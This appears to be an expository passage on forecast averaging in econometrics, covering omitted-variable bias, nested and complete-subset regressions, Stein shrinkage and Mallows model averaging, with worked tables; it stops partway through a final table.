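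The average always beats the worse of the two models in this setting. Hendry and Clements call this "insurance" against choosing the wrong model. It follows from the inequality for squared biases: the average cannot have a larger mean squared bias than the typical member or, therefore, than the worst. The result holds for any number of variables and either sign of the correlation. The insurance is more useful to a forecaster who does not know which model is better, since one who knew that r was −0.75 would use the w-model.

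With r = 0.75, the best weights that sum to one improve only slightly on equal weights. They are 0.61 on the w-model and 0.39 on the z-model, and they reduce the MSFE from 0.27 to 0.24. With r = −0.75, the best weights are 1.125 and −0.125, and they reduce the MSFE from 0.76 to 0.59. Almost all of this second improvement comes from dropping the z-model, since the w-model alone has an MSFE of 0.60. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* reports that negative weights are likely when forecasts are highly correlated, and the biases have a correlation of 0.75 when r = −0.75.

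### The simulation without shifts

These calculations assume a very large sample. To see whether they apply in small samples, Hendry and Clements simulated the case with r = 0.75 and no change in the variables' means, using 50,000 artificial samples at each of three sample sizes.

| Observations | w-model | z-model | Equal average | Estimated best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 1.14 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
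| 20 | 0.63 | 1.20 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 1.28 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

With 100 observations, the MSFEs match the theory to two decimals, and the estimated slopes average 1.50 on w and 2.13 on z, as the omitted-variable formula predicts. With 10 observations, all the forecasts are somewhat worse, but the averaged forecast still has about half the MSFE of the w-model. The benefit of averaging therefore does not depend on a large sample here. It comes mostly from offsetting biases, since the theory predicts the benefit even without estimation variance.

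In a second set of simulations, w and z were persistent, with each period's value equal to 0.9 times the previous value plus a new random part. This made their variances about five times as large, while the noise in y stayed the same. With 100 observations, the MSFE was 2.47 for the w-model, 5.36 for the z-model and 0.83 for the average. The average's MSFE was two thirds lower than the better model's, compared with 55 percent lower before, because omitted variables accounted for a larger share of the total error.

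All the simulations without shifts use the favourable correlation of 0.75. Hendry and Clements use a correlation of −0.75 only in experiments that also contain a shift, so the figure of 0.76 for the stable case comes only from their formula.

### One regression on both variables

An investigator with data on both w and z can forecast better by putting them in one regression than by averaging. That regression is correctly specified, and in a large sample its MSFE is 0.16, the noise variance. With 10 observations and normally distributed variables, estimating two coefficients raises its MSFE to about 0.21, still well below the average's 0.33. Hendry and Clements stress that in a stable world, pooling forecasts is generally worse than pooling the information, which gives the best forecast.

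This advantage in bias is general, because an average of linear regressions is itself a linear function of all the regressors that appear in any of them. Least squares on all of these regressors finds the linear function closest to μ, so for a stable population, no average of the smaller models can have a lower mean squared bias. In the example with r = 0.75, averaging reduces the distance to the joint regression from 0.4375 for the w-model to 0.109, but cannot eliminate it.

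Averaging can still be the better choice if the joint regression is unavailable or has too much estimation variance. Huang and Lee (2010), in *To Combine Forecasts or to Combine Information?*, note that the data behind different forecasts are often impossible or too expensive to bring together, as with surveys of professional forecasters. They also compare averaging with the joint regression when all the data are available. For two regressors with equal variances, the average has the lower MSFE if the noise variance divided by the sample size exceeds a threshold proportional to the squared bias of the average. The threshold therefore contains the same product of the two effects and the correlation as Hendry and Clements's formula, with the same sign. As the correlation approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero and the average has the lower MSFE even in fairly large samples.

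Huang and Lee also argue that the average can outperform the joint regression in a large sample if the joint regression is misspecified too, because it omits a relevant third variable. If the population is stable, any such advantage must disappear in the limit, because the joint regression converges to the best linear function of its two variables and the average is another linear function of the same two. A third variable that both methods omit may make the joint regression's estimates noisier, so it needs a larger sample to outperform the average, but the omission does not reverse the ranking of the biases.

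### Why nested models do not cancel each other's bias

In a pool of nested models, the largest model already includes every regressor in the pool, so averaging cannot reduce the bias below that of the best member. For example, the two coin models had squared biases of 1 and 0, and their equal average had a squared bias of 0.25.

Hansen derives the expected error of such an average for any number of nested models. Let model m have k_m coefficients, let P_m be the matrix that projects onto its regressors, and let model M be the largest. The averaged fitted values are P(w)y, where P(w) is the weighted average of the P's. Subtracting them from the true conditional means gives

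μ − P(w)y = (I − P(w))μ − P(w)e

The first term on the right is bias and the second is estimation error. Since the noise has mean zero, the expected sum of squares is the sum of squares of the bias plus the expected sum of squares of the estimation error.

The bias term is the weighted sum of the models' bias vectors, b_m = (I − P_m)μ. Its sum of squares contains a product b_l′b_m for every pair of models, each multiplied by the two weights. Suppose l is the smaller model. Projecting onto the larger model's regressors and then onto the smaller model's has the same effect as projecting onto the smaller model's alone, so P_lP_m = P_l, and

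(I − P_l)(I − P_m) = I − P_m

The product b_l′b_m is therefore μ′(I − P_m)μ. This is a_m, the sum of squared biases of the larger model.

For the estimation error, the same property makes the expected contribution of each pair equal to σ² times the number of coefficients in the smaller model. Collecting the terms gives Hansen's formula for the risk, the expected squared error summed over the n situations in the sample:

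w′(A + σ²Γ)w

Here w is the list of weights. For models l and m, the entry of A is the squared bias of the larger model, and the entry of Γ is the number of coefficients in the smaller model.

Adding regressors never increases the squared bias, so a_M is the smallest of the a's and no entry of A is below it. With non-negative weights that sum to one, w′Aw is a weighted average of those entries, so it is at least a_M, which limits how far averaging can reduce the bias. Negative weights do not remove this limit, because the average is still a linear function of the largest model's regressors.

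The entries of A also distinguish nested models from those of Hendry and Clements. The biases of two nested models can have opposite signs at individual observations, but their product summed over the sample is never negative. This is because the smaller model misses everything the larger one misses, and its additional bias is uncorrelated with the larger model's bias. In the two-variable case, each model includes what the other leaves out, and the average product of the biases can be strongly negative.

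Averaging nested models can nevertheless produce a better forecast than any of them, because it reduces estimation variance. The table uses the same series of uncorrelated regressors with squared coefficients of 1/j², now with a noise variance of 1 and 100 observations. It compares the model with the first 10 regressors, the model with the first 20, and their equal average. The figures exclude the noise in the new outcome.

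| Forecast | Mean squared bias | Estimation variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 regressors | 0.095 | 0.100 | 0.195 |
| First 20 regressors | 0.049 | 0.200 | 0.249 |
| Equal average | 0.060 | 0.125 | 0.185 |

The average has more bias than the larger model, but its variance is much nearer to that of the smaller one. In Γ, three of the four pairs have a coefficient count of 10 and one has a count of 20, so the variance is that of a model with 12.5 coefficients. For the squared bias, three of the four pairs have the larger model's bias. The variance and squared bias are therefore each three quarters of the way from the worse model's value to the better model's. Hansen shows that the weights minimising the risk always give some weight to at least two models, unless the smallest model has as little bias as the largest.

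A forecaster who hopes to cancel biases should therefore average models with different regressors rather than larger and smaller versions of one model. Hansen averaged nested autoregressions to forecast US growth, so the average could reduce variance but could not have less bias than the autoregression with twelve lags.

### Averaging every subset of a given size

Most practical pools are neither strictly nested nor as cleanly divided as w and z. One systematic way to obtain differently misspecified models is to run every regression that uses exactly k of the K candidate regressors. Elliott, Gargano and Timmermann (2013) propose this method in *Complete subset regressions* and weight the resulting forecasts equally. With K = 10 and k = 5, there are 252 regressions, and each regressor is missing from half of them.

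When the regressors are uncorrelated, each regression gives its included regressors the same coefficients as the full regression would, and gives the others zero. Each regressor is in a fraction k/K of the models, so averaging multiplies every coefficient of the full regression by k/K. Elliott and colleagues point out that this is the same as ridge regression, which deliberately shrinks all coefficients toward zero.

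Suppose K = 10, k = 5, each regressor has variance 1, the squared effects of the ten regressors sum to 0.2, and the noise variance divided by the sample size, σ²/T, is 0.01. The excess error (the MSFE minus the noise variance) is as follows.

| Forecast | Mean squared bias | Estimation variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical subset of five | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| All ten regressors | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
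| Average of all subsets of five | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.075 |

A typical subset regression estimates five of the ten coefficients and omits half of the summed squared effects, while the full regression estimates all ten and omits nothing. Averaging the subset regressions halves each coefficient of the full regression, so the average misses half of each effect. Its squared bias is therefore a quarter of the summed squared effects of 0.2, or 0.05, and its variance is a quarter of the full regression's 0.10, or 0.025.

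The typical model in this average omits real effects and is less accurate than the full regression, but the average is more accurate than both. It has half the squared bias and half the variance of a typical subset. The models' biases partly cancel because an effect that one subset misses is in another at full strength. The full regression has no bias here, so averaging adds bias and improves on it only by lowering variance. The lower bound on the bias of an average applies to subsets as well as nested models.

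The result also depends on the size of the effects. The average of the five-regressor models beats the full regression only if the squared effects sum to less than 0.3. If they summed to 0.8, the average's excess error would be 0.225, more than twice the full regression's 0.10. A single subset can also beat the average. If only five of the ten regressors mattered, the regression on those five would have an excess error of 0.05, but the forecaster would have to know which of the 252 five-regressor subsets to use.

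Correlation between the regressors changes the shrinkage through the omitted-variable formula. For K = 3 and k = 1, Elliott and colleagues show that the averaged coefficient on the first regressor tends to

⅓[β₁ + β₂ · cov(x₁, x₂)/var(x₁) + β₃ · cov(x₁, x₃)/var(x₁)]

Dividing by three shrinks the coefficient, but the last two terms add back part of the effects of the regressors omitted from the one-variable model. If the three effects and the regressors' variances are all 1 and every correlation is 0.75, each one-variable slope is 2.5, so the averaged coefficient is 0.83, close to the correct value of 1. The mean squared bias falls from 1.25 for a single one-variable model to 0.21 for the average. If the regressors were uncorrelated, the averaged coefficient would be only 0.33.

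Hendry and Clements's average of the w-model and the z-model is the smallest case of this method, with K = 2 and k = 1. In both cases, when the regressors reinforce one another, omitted-variable bias inflates the coefficients and averaging shrinks them, so the two distortions offset each other. Elliott and colleagues therefore describe omitted-variable bias as useful for forecasting when the regressors have strong positive correlations.

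In their simulations, the best subset size depended on the correlation between regressors. They used eight regressors and 100 observations, and set each true coefficient to the noise standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, which is small enough to be hard to detect. They compared each method's mean squared error with that of a forecast that uses only the past average. When the regressors were uncorrelated, averages of four-variable models did best, reducing the error by 3.5 percent, while the full regression increased it by 1.2 percent. When every pair had a correlation of 0.95, averages of one-variable models did best, reducing the error by 37.6 percent, compared with 32.6 percent for the full regression. The most misspecified models thus gave the best average when each regressor contained largely the same information as the others.

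### Forecasting US stock returns

Elliott and colleagues tested the method on quarterly US stock returns in excess of the Treasury bill rate. Their 12 candidate predictors included the dividend yield, inflation, interest rate spreads and the ratio of investment to capital. For each quarter from 1965 to 2010, they estimated the regressions using only earlier data and compared the forecasts with the average of past returns, which is hard to beat because stock returns are noisy.

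| Forecast | Reduction in mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Average of all one-variable models | 3.0% |
| Average of all two-variable models | 4.1% |
| Average of all three-variable models | 3.9% |
| Average of all six-variable models | 0.1% |
| One regression on all 12 predictors | −16.9% |
| Best single predictor, the investment-to-capital ratio | 2.3% |

The regression with all 12 predictors did far worse than using no predictors. Only five of the predictors beat the benchmark on their own, but the average of all 12 one-variable forecasts beat the best individual forecast. Adding a second variable to each model improved the average slightly more, but with six or more variables per model the gain was negligible or negative.

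The 4.1 percent reduction benefits from hindsight, because nobody in 1965 knew that two-variable models would do best. When Elliott and colleagues chose k each quarter from its past performance, the reduction for 1970 to 2010 was 1.5 percent. This was better than the alternatives they tested in the same way, including ridge regression at 0.7 percent, but the improvement over the benchmark was significant only at the 10 percent level.

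The averages were more accurate, but these results don't show how much of the gain came from reduced bias. Elliott and colleagues report that averages of three-variable models had the smallest bias, but they measure average bias over the whole period, which can be small even when the conditional bias is large. The full regression omits none of the 12 predictors yet performed very poorly, which suggests that estimation variance was the larger problem.

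Huang and Lee reached a similar result when forecasting stock returns above the safe rate at monthly, quarterly and annual horizons. Averages with equal or nearly equal weights did better than every method that put the predictors into a single model, including methods that first condensed them into a few common components to limit the number of coefficients. When there are more predictors than observations, ordinary least squares cannot estimate the full regression, but it can estimate regressions on small subsets of the predictors. In *Complete subset regressions with large-dimensional sets of predictors*, Elliott, Gargano and Timmermann (2015) extend their method to that case and apply it to US unemployment, output growth and inflation. In their simulations, the method compares favourably with other methods when there are many predictors and each has only a weak effect.

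## When does leaving out a real effect improve the forecast?

If a variable has a real but weak effect, leaving it out can add less error through bias than estimating its coefficient would add through variance. The average of the forecasts from a model with the variable and a model without it can then be more accurate than either forecast.

### One weak predictor

Suppose y = βx + e, where x has mean 0 and variance 1 and the noise e has variance σ². The small model omits x and always forecasts 0. The large model estimates β by least squares from T past observations. The excess error is β² for the small model and about σ²/T for the large one, so the small model is more accurate if |β| < σ/√T.

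A pooled forecast that puts weight α on the small model multiplies the least-squares estimate of β by 1 − α. It therefore misses a share α of the true effect and keeps a share 1 − α of the estimation error, and its excess error is

α²β² + (1 − α)²σ²/T

The derivative with respect to α is zero when αβ² = (1 − α)σ²/T. The best weight on the small model is therefore

α = (σ²/T)/(β² + σ²/T)

With this weight the excess error is β² times α, which is lower than either model's unless β is zero. The table gives the excess errors for T = 100 and σ = 1.

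| β | Small model | Large model | Equal average | Best weight on small model | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.0025 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.010 | 0.0031 | 0.8 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.009 |

At β = 0.1 the two models are equally accurate, and averaging them equally halves the excess error. At β = 0.2 the best average puts only a fifth of the weight on the small model, and its excess error is 0.002 lower than the large model's. Equal weights do worse there than the large model alone. They beat both models only if the larger excess error is less than three times the smaller, which here means a β between about 0.06 and 0.17. All of the gain over the large model comes from lower variance, because the large model has no bias to reduce.

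The break-even effect of 0.1 is one standard error of its estimate, whereas a conventional significance test requires an estimate of about two standard errors. If β is 0.15, including x improves the forecast, but its estimated effect would be statistically insignificant about two times in three.

### Effects that shrink as the sample grows

Standard large-sample theory holds β fixed while T increases. The estimation variance then vanishes but the bias from omission does not, so the large model always forecasts better once T is large enough. This result is correct but of little help to someone with only 100 observations. With β = 0.1, the best weight on the small model is 0.5 at T = 100 and falls to 0.01 at T = 10,000.

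Theorists therefore often assume a local-to-zero effect, β = δ/√T, where δ stays fixed as T grows. The squared bias from omission is then δ²/T and the estimation variance is σ²/T, so both shrink at the same rate and the best weight is σ²/(δ² + σ²) at every sample size. In the example, β = 0.1 at T = 100 corresponds to δ = 1. Under this assumption, β would be 0.05 at T = 400 and 0.01 at T = 10,000, and the best weight would stay at 0.5.

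*Distribution Theory of the Least Squares Averaging Estimator* (Liu, 2014) explains that theorists assume the effects shrink at the rate 1/√T because this preserves the trade-off between bias and variance. If the effects shrank more slowly, bias would dominate and only the full model would be worth using. If they shrank faster, the bias would disappear and the smallest model would always be best.

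The local-to-zero assumption is a mathematical device and does not describe how coefficients behave. Hansen (2014), in *Model averaging, asymptotic risk, and regressor groups*, points out that the same results would hold exactly in finite samples if the errors were assumed to be normal with a known variance. With local-to-zero effects, the results can be derived as approximations without assuming normality.

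### The weight as a signal-to-noise ratio

Clark and McCracken (2007), in *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models*, extend the calculation to a large model with k additional predictors. If the errors have equal variance and the forecast is for one period ahead, the best weight on the small model is

α = 1/(1 + signal/noise), with signal = Tβ′Sβ and noise = kσ²

Here β contains the k additional coefficients, and S is the covariance matrix of the part of the additional predictors that the small model's regressors cannot predict. For one additional predictor with variance 1, uncorrelated with the others, the weight equals the one derived above. The weight on the small model falls as the sample grows, because the signal is proportional to T and the noise is not.

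The matrix S matters because a regressor already in the model may contain much of the new predictor's information. Suppose a predictor with variance 1 and an effect of 0.2 has a correlation of 0.9 with an included regressor. That regressor leaves only 19 percent of the predictor's variance unexplained, so omitting the predictor adds 0.04 × 0.19 = 0.0076 to the mean squared forecast error. With T = 100 and σ = 1, estimating its coefficient adds 0.01, as before. If the choice is between the two models, the forecaster should omit the predictor, even though its effect is twice the break-even size for an uncorrelated predictor.

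In practice the forecaster has to estimate the signal and the noise. Clark and McCracken use least-squares estimates, which turn the ratio of signal to noise into the F-statistic for testing whether the additional coefficients are all zero. The small model's estimated weight is then 1/(1 + F). F overstates the signal on average, because squared estimates include sampling error as well as the true effects. They therefore also try F − 1 in place of F, with a minimum of zero, which gives the small model a weight of 1/F, or 1 if F is below 1. When F is 2, the two versions give the small model weights of one third and one half.

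### Simulations and inflation forecasts

Clark and McCracken tested these weights on simulated data that resembled quarterly US inflation. The small model was an autoregression for the change in inflation. The large model added one coefficient for the output gap (how far output is from its estimated potential), three for the output gap and food and energy prices, or five for five summary measures of the business cycle. The forecaster started with 80 observations and re-estimated the models each quarter. Each case used 10,000 simulated histories.

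In one set of experiments, the additional effects were just strong enough to make the two models equally accurate at the start. In another, their sizes were estimated from actual US data. The table gives average MSFEs for 20 one-quarter-ahead forecasts, divided by the small model's.

| Added coefficients | Size of effects | Large model | Best weight, if known | Weight 1/(1 + F) | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
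| 1 | Break-even | 1.002 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 3 | Break-even | 1.003 | 0.983 | 0.989 | 0.982 |
| 5 | Break-even | 1.009 | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.974 |
| 1 | As estimated | 0.954 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.959 |
| 3 | As estimated | 0.845 | 0.840 | 0.843 | 0.866 |
| 5 | As estimated | 0.944 | 0.924 | 0.928 | 0.927 |

At break-even, where signal equals noise, the best average should in theory lower the MSFE by kσ²/(2T), half of what estimation error adds to it. The predicted reductions in the three cases are about 0.6, 1.7 and 2.8 percent of the small model's MSFE, close to the simulated reductions of 0.6, 1.7 and 2.6 percent. Estimating the weight removed between about a third and two thirds of this gain. Equal weights kept all of it because the best weight was close to one half. With three strong effects, however, equal weights were clearly worse than the large model alone.

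Averaging is more valuable in shorter samples. For the first forecast with five additional coefficients of the estimated size, the large model was 5.3 percent more accurate than the autoregression when the sample had 80 observations, but 6.4 percent less accurate when it had 40. The equal average was still 4.3 percent more accurate than the autoregression with 40 observations.

These advantages are hard to see in a short record. With three break-even effects, the equal average did at least as well as the autoregression over 20 quarters in only 58 percent of the simulated histories, so a forecaster who judged the methods on five years would often have rejected the better one.

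Clark and McCracken then forecast actual US inflation excluding food and energy from 1985 to 2006, with models estimated on data from 1961 onward. The table gives the MSFEs of the one-year-ahead forecasts relative to the autoregression's.

| Predictors added to the autoregression | Large model | Weight 1/(1 + F) | Weight from F − 1 | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output gap | 1.044 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.906 |
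| Output gap, food and energy prices | 1.380 | 1.081 | 1.020 | 0.871 |
| One business-cycle factor | 1.034 | 0.986 | 0.978 | 0.950 |
| Two factors | 0.971 | 0.879 | 0.866 | 0.854 |
| Three factors | 0.879 | 0.791 | 0.781 | 0.782 |
| Five factors | 1.001 | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.794 |

The estimated weights always improved on the large model, here and one quarter ahead. The equal average beat the large model and the autoregression in all 12 comparisons. It also always beat Bayesian model averaging, which weights models by their estimated probability of being true.

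Lower estimation variance probably does not explain all of this. In the second row, the large model was 38 percent worse than the autoregression, yet averaging the two reduced forecast error by 13 percent. In the matching simulation with break-even effects, the equal average reduced it by only 4 percent at this horizon. The difference could be luck, since the data cover a single two-decade history, but a changing relationship between the predictors and inflation could also make the two models' errors offset each other.

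### Averages over many models

With several weak predictors, the forecaster can average any subset of the possible models. In *Rejoinder to the discussants*, Hjort and Claeskens (2003) defend a general theory for this case, which they had set out in two papers. They divide the parameters into protected ones, which every model includes, and uncertain ones, which a model may leave out and which are local to zero. Variance and squared bias are then both proportional to 1/T, which makes them "exchangeable currencies".

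For linear regression, Hjort and Claeskens derive the error of any one model in the pool. Suppose there are p protected coefficients and the model includes s of the uncertain ones. If the uncertain regressors have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with all the others, T times the model's excess error tends to

(p + s)σ² + the sum of δ² over the uncertain effects that the model leaves out

A regressor is therefore worth including on its own if its δ² exceeds σ², which is the break-even rule for a single predictor again.

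The theory can also be applied to a single quantity, such as the forecast for a particular situation, and the answer may differ. Suppose T = 100, σ = 1 and two uncorrelated predictors each have an effect of 0.2. Leaving both out adds 0.08 to the MSFE on average, whereas estimating both adds 0.02. But when one predictor equals 1 and the other equals −1, their effects cancel, so the model without them has no bias, while the model with both still has an estimation variance of 0.02. Hjort and Claeskens use the term "tolerance" for the amount a simple model can omit before it becomes worse than the larger one. This tolerance depends on the quantity of interest.

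Liu and Kuo (2016), in *Model Averaging in Predictive Regressions*, use the framework to choose forecast weights. They write the large-sample error of a pooled forecast as w′ψw, where w is the list of weights. The entry of ψ for each pair of models is the average product of their biases plus a term for the covariance of their estimation errors. Unlike the earlier formula for nested models, this one allows errors with unequal variances and any collection of subsets of predictors. Quadratic programming, a standard numerical method, finds the non-negative weights summing to one that minimise this error.

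The biases depend on the unknown δ's, which Liu and Kuo estimate as √T times the coefficients from the full regression. One version of their method subtracts the sampling error that squaring these estimates adds, and with equal error variances it produces the same weights as the Mallows criterion. The other version doesn't subtract this error, and it did better in most of their simulations. With two nested models, the two versions reduce to the capped weight 1/F and to 1/(1 + F), respectively, the same pair that Clark and McCracken used. Liu and Kuo also considered choosing weights for the current values of the predictors instead of for average accuracy, but those weights were unstable in simulations.

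They applied the method to quarterly US stock returns in excess of the Treasury bill rate. Ten predictors, including the dividend yield, inflation and the difference in yield between risky and safe bonds, gave 1,025 models. For each quarter from 1965 to 2011, they re-estimated the models and weights on data from 1947 up to that point. The version without the correction reduced the mean squared error by 2.23 percent relative to forecasting with the average of past returns, with a p-value of 0.025. It also had a lower cumulative error than weights from the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, two common measures of fit that penalise larger models. Forecasts with either of those weights were ahead of the historical average before 1997 but not afterward.

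Equally weighted averages of all four-variable or all five-variable models did about as well as the plug-in weights, and those of smaller or larger models did worse. The plug-in method's advantage in this application was that the forecaster did not need to know the best model size beforehand. Liu and Kuo note that this size was slightly larger than the one Elliott and colleagues had found for US stock returns, so it is evidently not easy to guess.

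### Objections to local effects

In this theory, δ cannot be estimated precisely, however large the sample. Its estimate, √T times the least-squares coefficient, is centred on δ, but the variance stays at σ² as T grows because the effect shrinks as fast as the standard error. With δ = 1 and σ = 1, 95 percent of the estimates lie between about −1 and 3. Over this range, the weight on the small model, 1/F capped at 1, varies from 1 down to about 0.11, while the best weight is 0.5.

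Clark and McCracken acknowledge that their formula requires a quantity they cannot estimate consistently, and use simulations to show that rough estimates still help. Liu shows that the randomness of estimated weights also affects confidence intervals. Unlike averages with fixed weights, averages with estimated weights are not normally distributed in large samples, so conventional confidence intervals around them contain the true value too rarely.

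Other critics doubted that omitted effects are small. Hjort and Claeskens report that Raftery and Zheng questioned whether it is realistic for effects to depend on the sample size, and raised cases where some of the uncertain coefficients are substantial. Ishwaran and Rao argued that the framework suits regression poorly because an analyst choosing among regressors wants to find exactly which coefficients are not zero.

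Hjort and Claeskens reply that they do not believe a parameter changes when a sample grows from 100 to 101 observations. They use the limit to approximate the error at the sample size at hand, and the approximation is exact for the mean in a linear regression with fixed model weights. They add that δ may be large, in which case the estimates will show it and any sensible weighting scheme will put nearly all the weight on the full model. A skilled modeller should in any case keep the coefficients that are likely to be substantial in every model. They see finding every non-zero coefficient as a different task from prediction, where including an effect of 0.01 may do more harm than good.

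The reply is convincing for very small and very large effects, because a weighting scheme can discard the small ones and keep the large ones without knowing their exact size. It is less convincing for effects of two or three standard errors. Omitting one of these makes the forecast noticeably worse, but the effect can look smaller in the data than it is, by chance.

### Groups of four and Stein shrinkage

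With one weak predictor, an average that uses an estimated weight can forecast worse than the large model. The table gives excess errors for the capped weight 1/F, again with T = 100 and σ = 1. The calculation assumes uncorrelated predictors with variance 1 and normal errors with a known variance. In the last two columns, the large model adds four predictors with equal effects, which the forecaster includes or omits as a group.

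| Effect of each predictor | One predictor, large model | One predictor, average | Four predictors, large model | Four predictors, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0033 | 0.040 | 0.0054 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.0086 | 0.040 | 0.0281 |
| 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.0145 | 0.040 | 0.0397 |

With one predictor and an effect of 0.2, the average's excess error is 45 percent larger than the large model's. With four predictors, the average is better in every row. Hansen proves that Mallows averaging has lower asymptotic risk than the full regression for all coefficient values if the errors have equal variance and each model in a nested sequence adds at least four regressors to the one before. Asymptotic risk is the large-sample squared error of the estimates, scaled by the sample size and weighted to correspond to forecast error.

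The number four comes from a result about shrinkage. With two models, where the smaller one has no regressors, Mallows averaging multiplies each coefficient of the full regression by

1 − c/(kF), or by zero if this is negative

where k is the number of coefficients and c = k. This is the form of estimator that James and Stein introduced in 1961, after Stein had shown in 1956 that least squares is not the best possible estimator of three or more coefficients under normal errors. The shrunken estimates have a lower total squared error than least squares at every value of the true coefficients if c is above zero and no more than 2(k − 2). James and Stein recommended c = k − 2, which satisfies the condition for any k above two. The Mallows choice c = k satisfies it only if k ≤ 2(k − 2), which means that k must be at least four.

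Grouping helps because F averages the evidence from all the coefficients in the group, so it measures the strength of their combined signal with less noise. The drawback is that the forecaster shrinks every coefficient in a group by the same proportion, so when a group contains one strong effect and three useless regressors, all four coefficients keep most of their estimated size.

Hansen's guarantee holds even if the forecaster does not put the most useful regressors first, although a good ordering increases the gain. The sufficient group size depends on r, the ratio of the largest error variance in any situation to the smallest. With ordinary Mallows weights, it is 4r/(2 − r), which rises to 12 when r is 1.5, and the theorem gives no guarantee once r reaches 2. With penalties adjusted for unequal variances, groups of 4r are enough, or six when r is 1.5.

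In simulations with 12 regressors and between 50 and 1,000 observations, averaging the four models with 0, 4, 8 and 12 regressors always gave a lower error than the full regression, while averaging all 13 nested models sometimes gave a higher error. When Hansen reversed the order of the regressors, so that the least important came first, the four-model average became somewhat less accurate but was still more accurate than the full regression.

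The one exception was in autoregressions with 12 lags, where the grouped average did worse than the full regression when the sample was small and the series was highly persistent. Hansen suspects that the large-sample approximations become unreliable in such series. The theorem is therefore not a guarantee for forecasts of inflation or interest rates, which often drift for years. It also covers only nested models, because the proof depends on the nesting.

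### When the largest model is wrong too

The theories above mostly assume that the largest model is correct, as Hjort and Claeskens say of their own work. They explain how much a forecaster can gain by leaving out effects that the largest model contains, but not how to handle effects missing from every model. Recent work addresses that problem with similar tools.

González-Casasús and Schorfheide (2025), in *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs*, study vector autoregressions, which predict several series from their own and one another's past values. They assume the true process also contains patterns that no finite number of lags can reproduce, and that these patterns shrink in proportion to 1/√T. The misspecification, like δ, is then "too small" to estimate consistently, but they can still construct an unbiased estimate of the forecast error. They use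 it to choose the number of lags, how strongly to shrink the coefficients, and whether to forecast several periods ahead in one regression or by repeating one-period forecasts. Repeated one-period forecasts usually have less variance but more bias when the model is wrong.

In their simulations, this method was only slightly less accurate than standard Bayesian shrinkage when the model was correct, and substantially more accurate when the model was misspecified. The standard approach chooses the amount of shrinkage by how well the whole model explains the data, regardless of the forecast horizon. This suggests that a forecaster who suspects misspecification should choose the amount of shrinkage by estimated forecast error at the horizon being forecast.

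Doubts about a model do not always justify a different estimator. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, consider a researcher who judges an estimator by its worst-case expected loss over many possible data distributions, with a penalty for distributions far from the model. Under squared error, maximum likelihood is still optimal in large samples if the researcher puts no further restrictions on how the model might fail. For a regression with normal errors, the maximum likelihood estimator is least squares. If the researcher has certain kinds of information about the possible failure, the best estimator adds a linear correction to maximum likelihood.

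This is consistent with the results on averaging, because the criteria are different. Andrews and colleagues look for the lowest possible worst case, and several estimators can share the same worst case. For example, in a correct model with normal errors, Stein shrinkage has a worst-case risk no higher than that of least squares, and a much lower risk when the true effects are close to zero.

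## How can weights be chosen when every model is wrong?

The best weights depend on each model's bias, which depends on the unknown conditional mean μ. A forecaster can instead use past data to estimate the error of every possible average, then choose the weights with the lowest estimated error. This method does not require any model to be correct. The estimate cannot be based only on how well an average fits past data, because that fit makes large models look better than they are.

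### Correcting the fit for the number of coefficients

When a forecaster adds a useless regressor to a model, least squares fits the regressor's chance correlation with the noise, so the sum of squared residuals falls by σ² on average. But the sum of squared distances between the fitted values and μ rises by σ² on average. The change in the squared residuals therefore understates the change in the true squared error by 2σ² on average.

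If an average gives this model a weight of one half, the squared residuals fall by 0.75σ² and the squared distances rise by 0.25σ². The discrepancy is now σ², so it is proportional to the weight.

The general derivation follows the same logic. As before, P(w) is the weighted average of the models' projection matrices, so the residuals are y − P(w)y = [μ − P(w)y] + e. Squaring and summing over the n observations gives

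RSS(w) = L(w) + e′e + 2e′[μ − P(w)y]

Here L(w) is the loss, the sum of squared distances between μ and the averaged fitted values. The term e′e does not depend on the weights and averages nσ². The last term equals 2e′(I − P(w))μ − 2e′P(w)e. Its first part averages zero. Its second part averages −2σ² times the trace of P(w), the sum of the matrix's diagonal elements. The trace of a projection matrix is the number of coefficients in the model, so the trace of P(w) is k(w) = Σ w_m k_m, the weighted number of coefficients. Therefore

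expected RSS(w) = expected L(w) + nσ² − 2σ²k(w)

Adding 2σ²k(w) to the residual sum of squares removes the distortion. The result is the Mallows criterion for averages:

C(w) = RSS(w) + 2σ²k(w)

The expected value of the Mallows criterion is the expected loss plus nσ². Since nσ² is the same for all weights, the weights that minimize the expected criterion also minimize the expected loss. Mallows proposed the criterion in 1973 for selecting a single model, and Hansen extended it to averages in 2007. In 2008, Hansen showed that the result holds approximately for stationary time series, whose statistical properties do not change over time. He also showed that the in-sample loss per observation then approximates the error of a one-step-ahead forecast, apart from the noise in the new observation.

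### Calculating the weights

Mallows model averaging (MMA) takes four steps:

1. Estimate every model by least squares and keep its residuals.
2. Estimate σ² from the largest model, as its sum of squared residuals divided by n minus its number of coefficients.
3. Find the non-negative weights summing to one that minimise C(w).
4. Apply those weights to the models' forecasts.

Quadratic programming solves the third step almost instantly, and the solution often gives many models a weight of exactly zero. Hansen warns against allowing negative weights because they performed terribly in practice.

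For two nested models, the weights can be calculated with a formula. If a model with 2 coefficients has a residual sum of squares of 410 on 100 observations, and a larger model with 5 coefficients has one of 380, the estimate of σ² is 380/95 = 4. Let w be the smaller model's weight. Because the models are nested, the average's residual sum of squares is 380 + 30w², and the penalty is 8(5 − 3w). Their total is lowest when 60w = 24, so w = 0.4.

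| Forecast | Squared residuals | Weighted number of coefficients | Penalty | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 410 | 2 | 16 | 426 |
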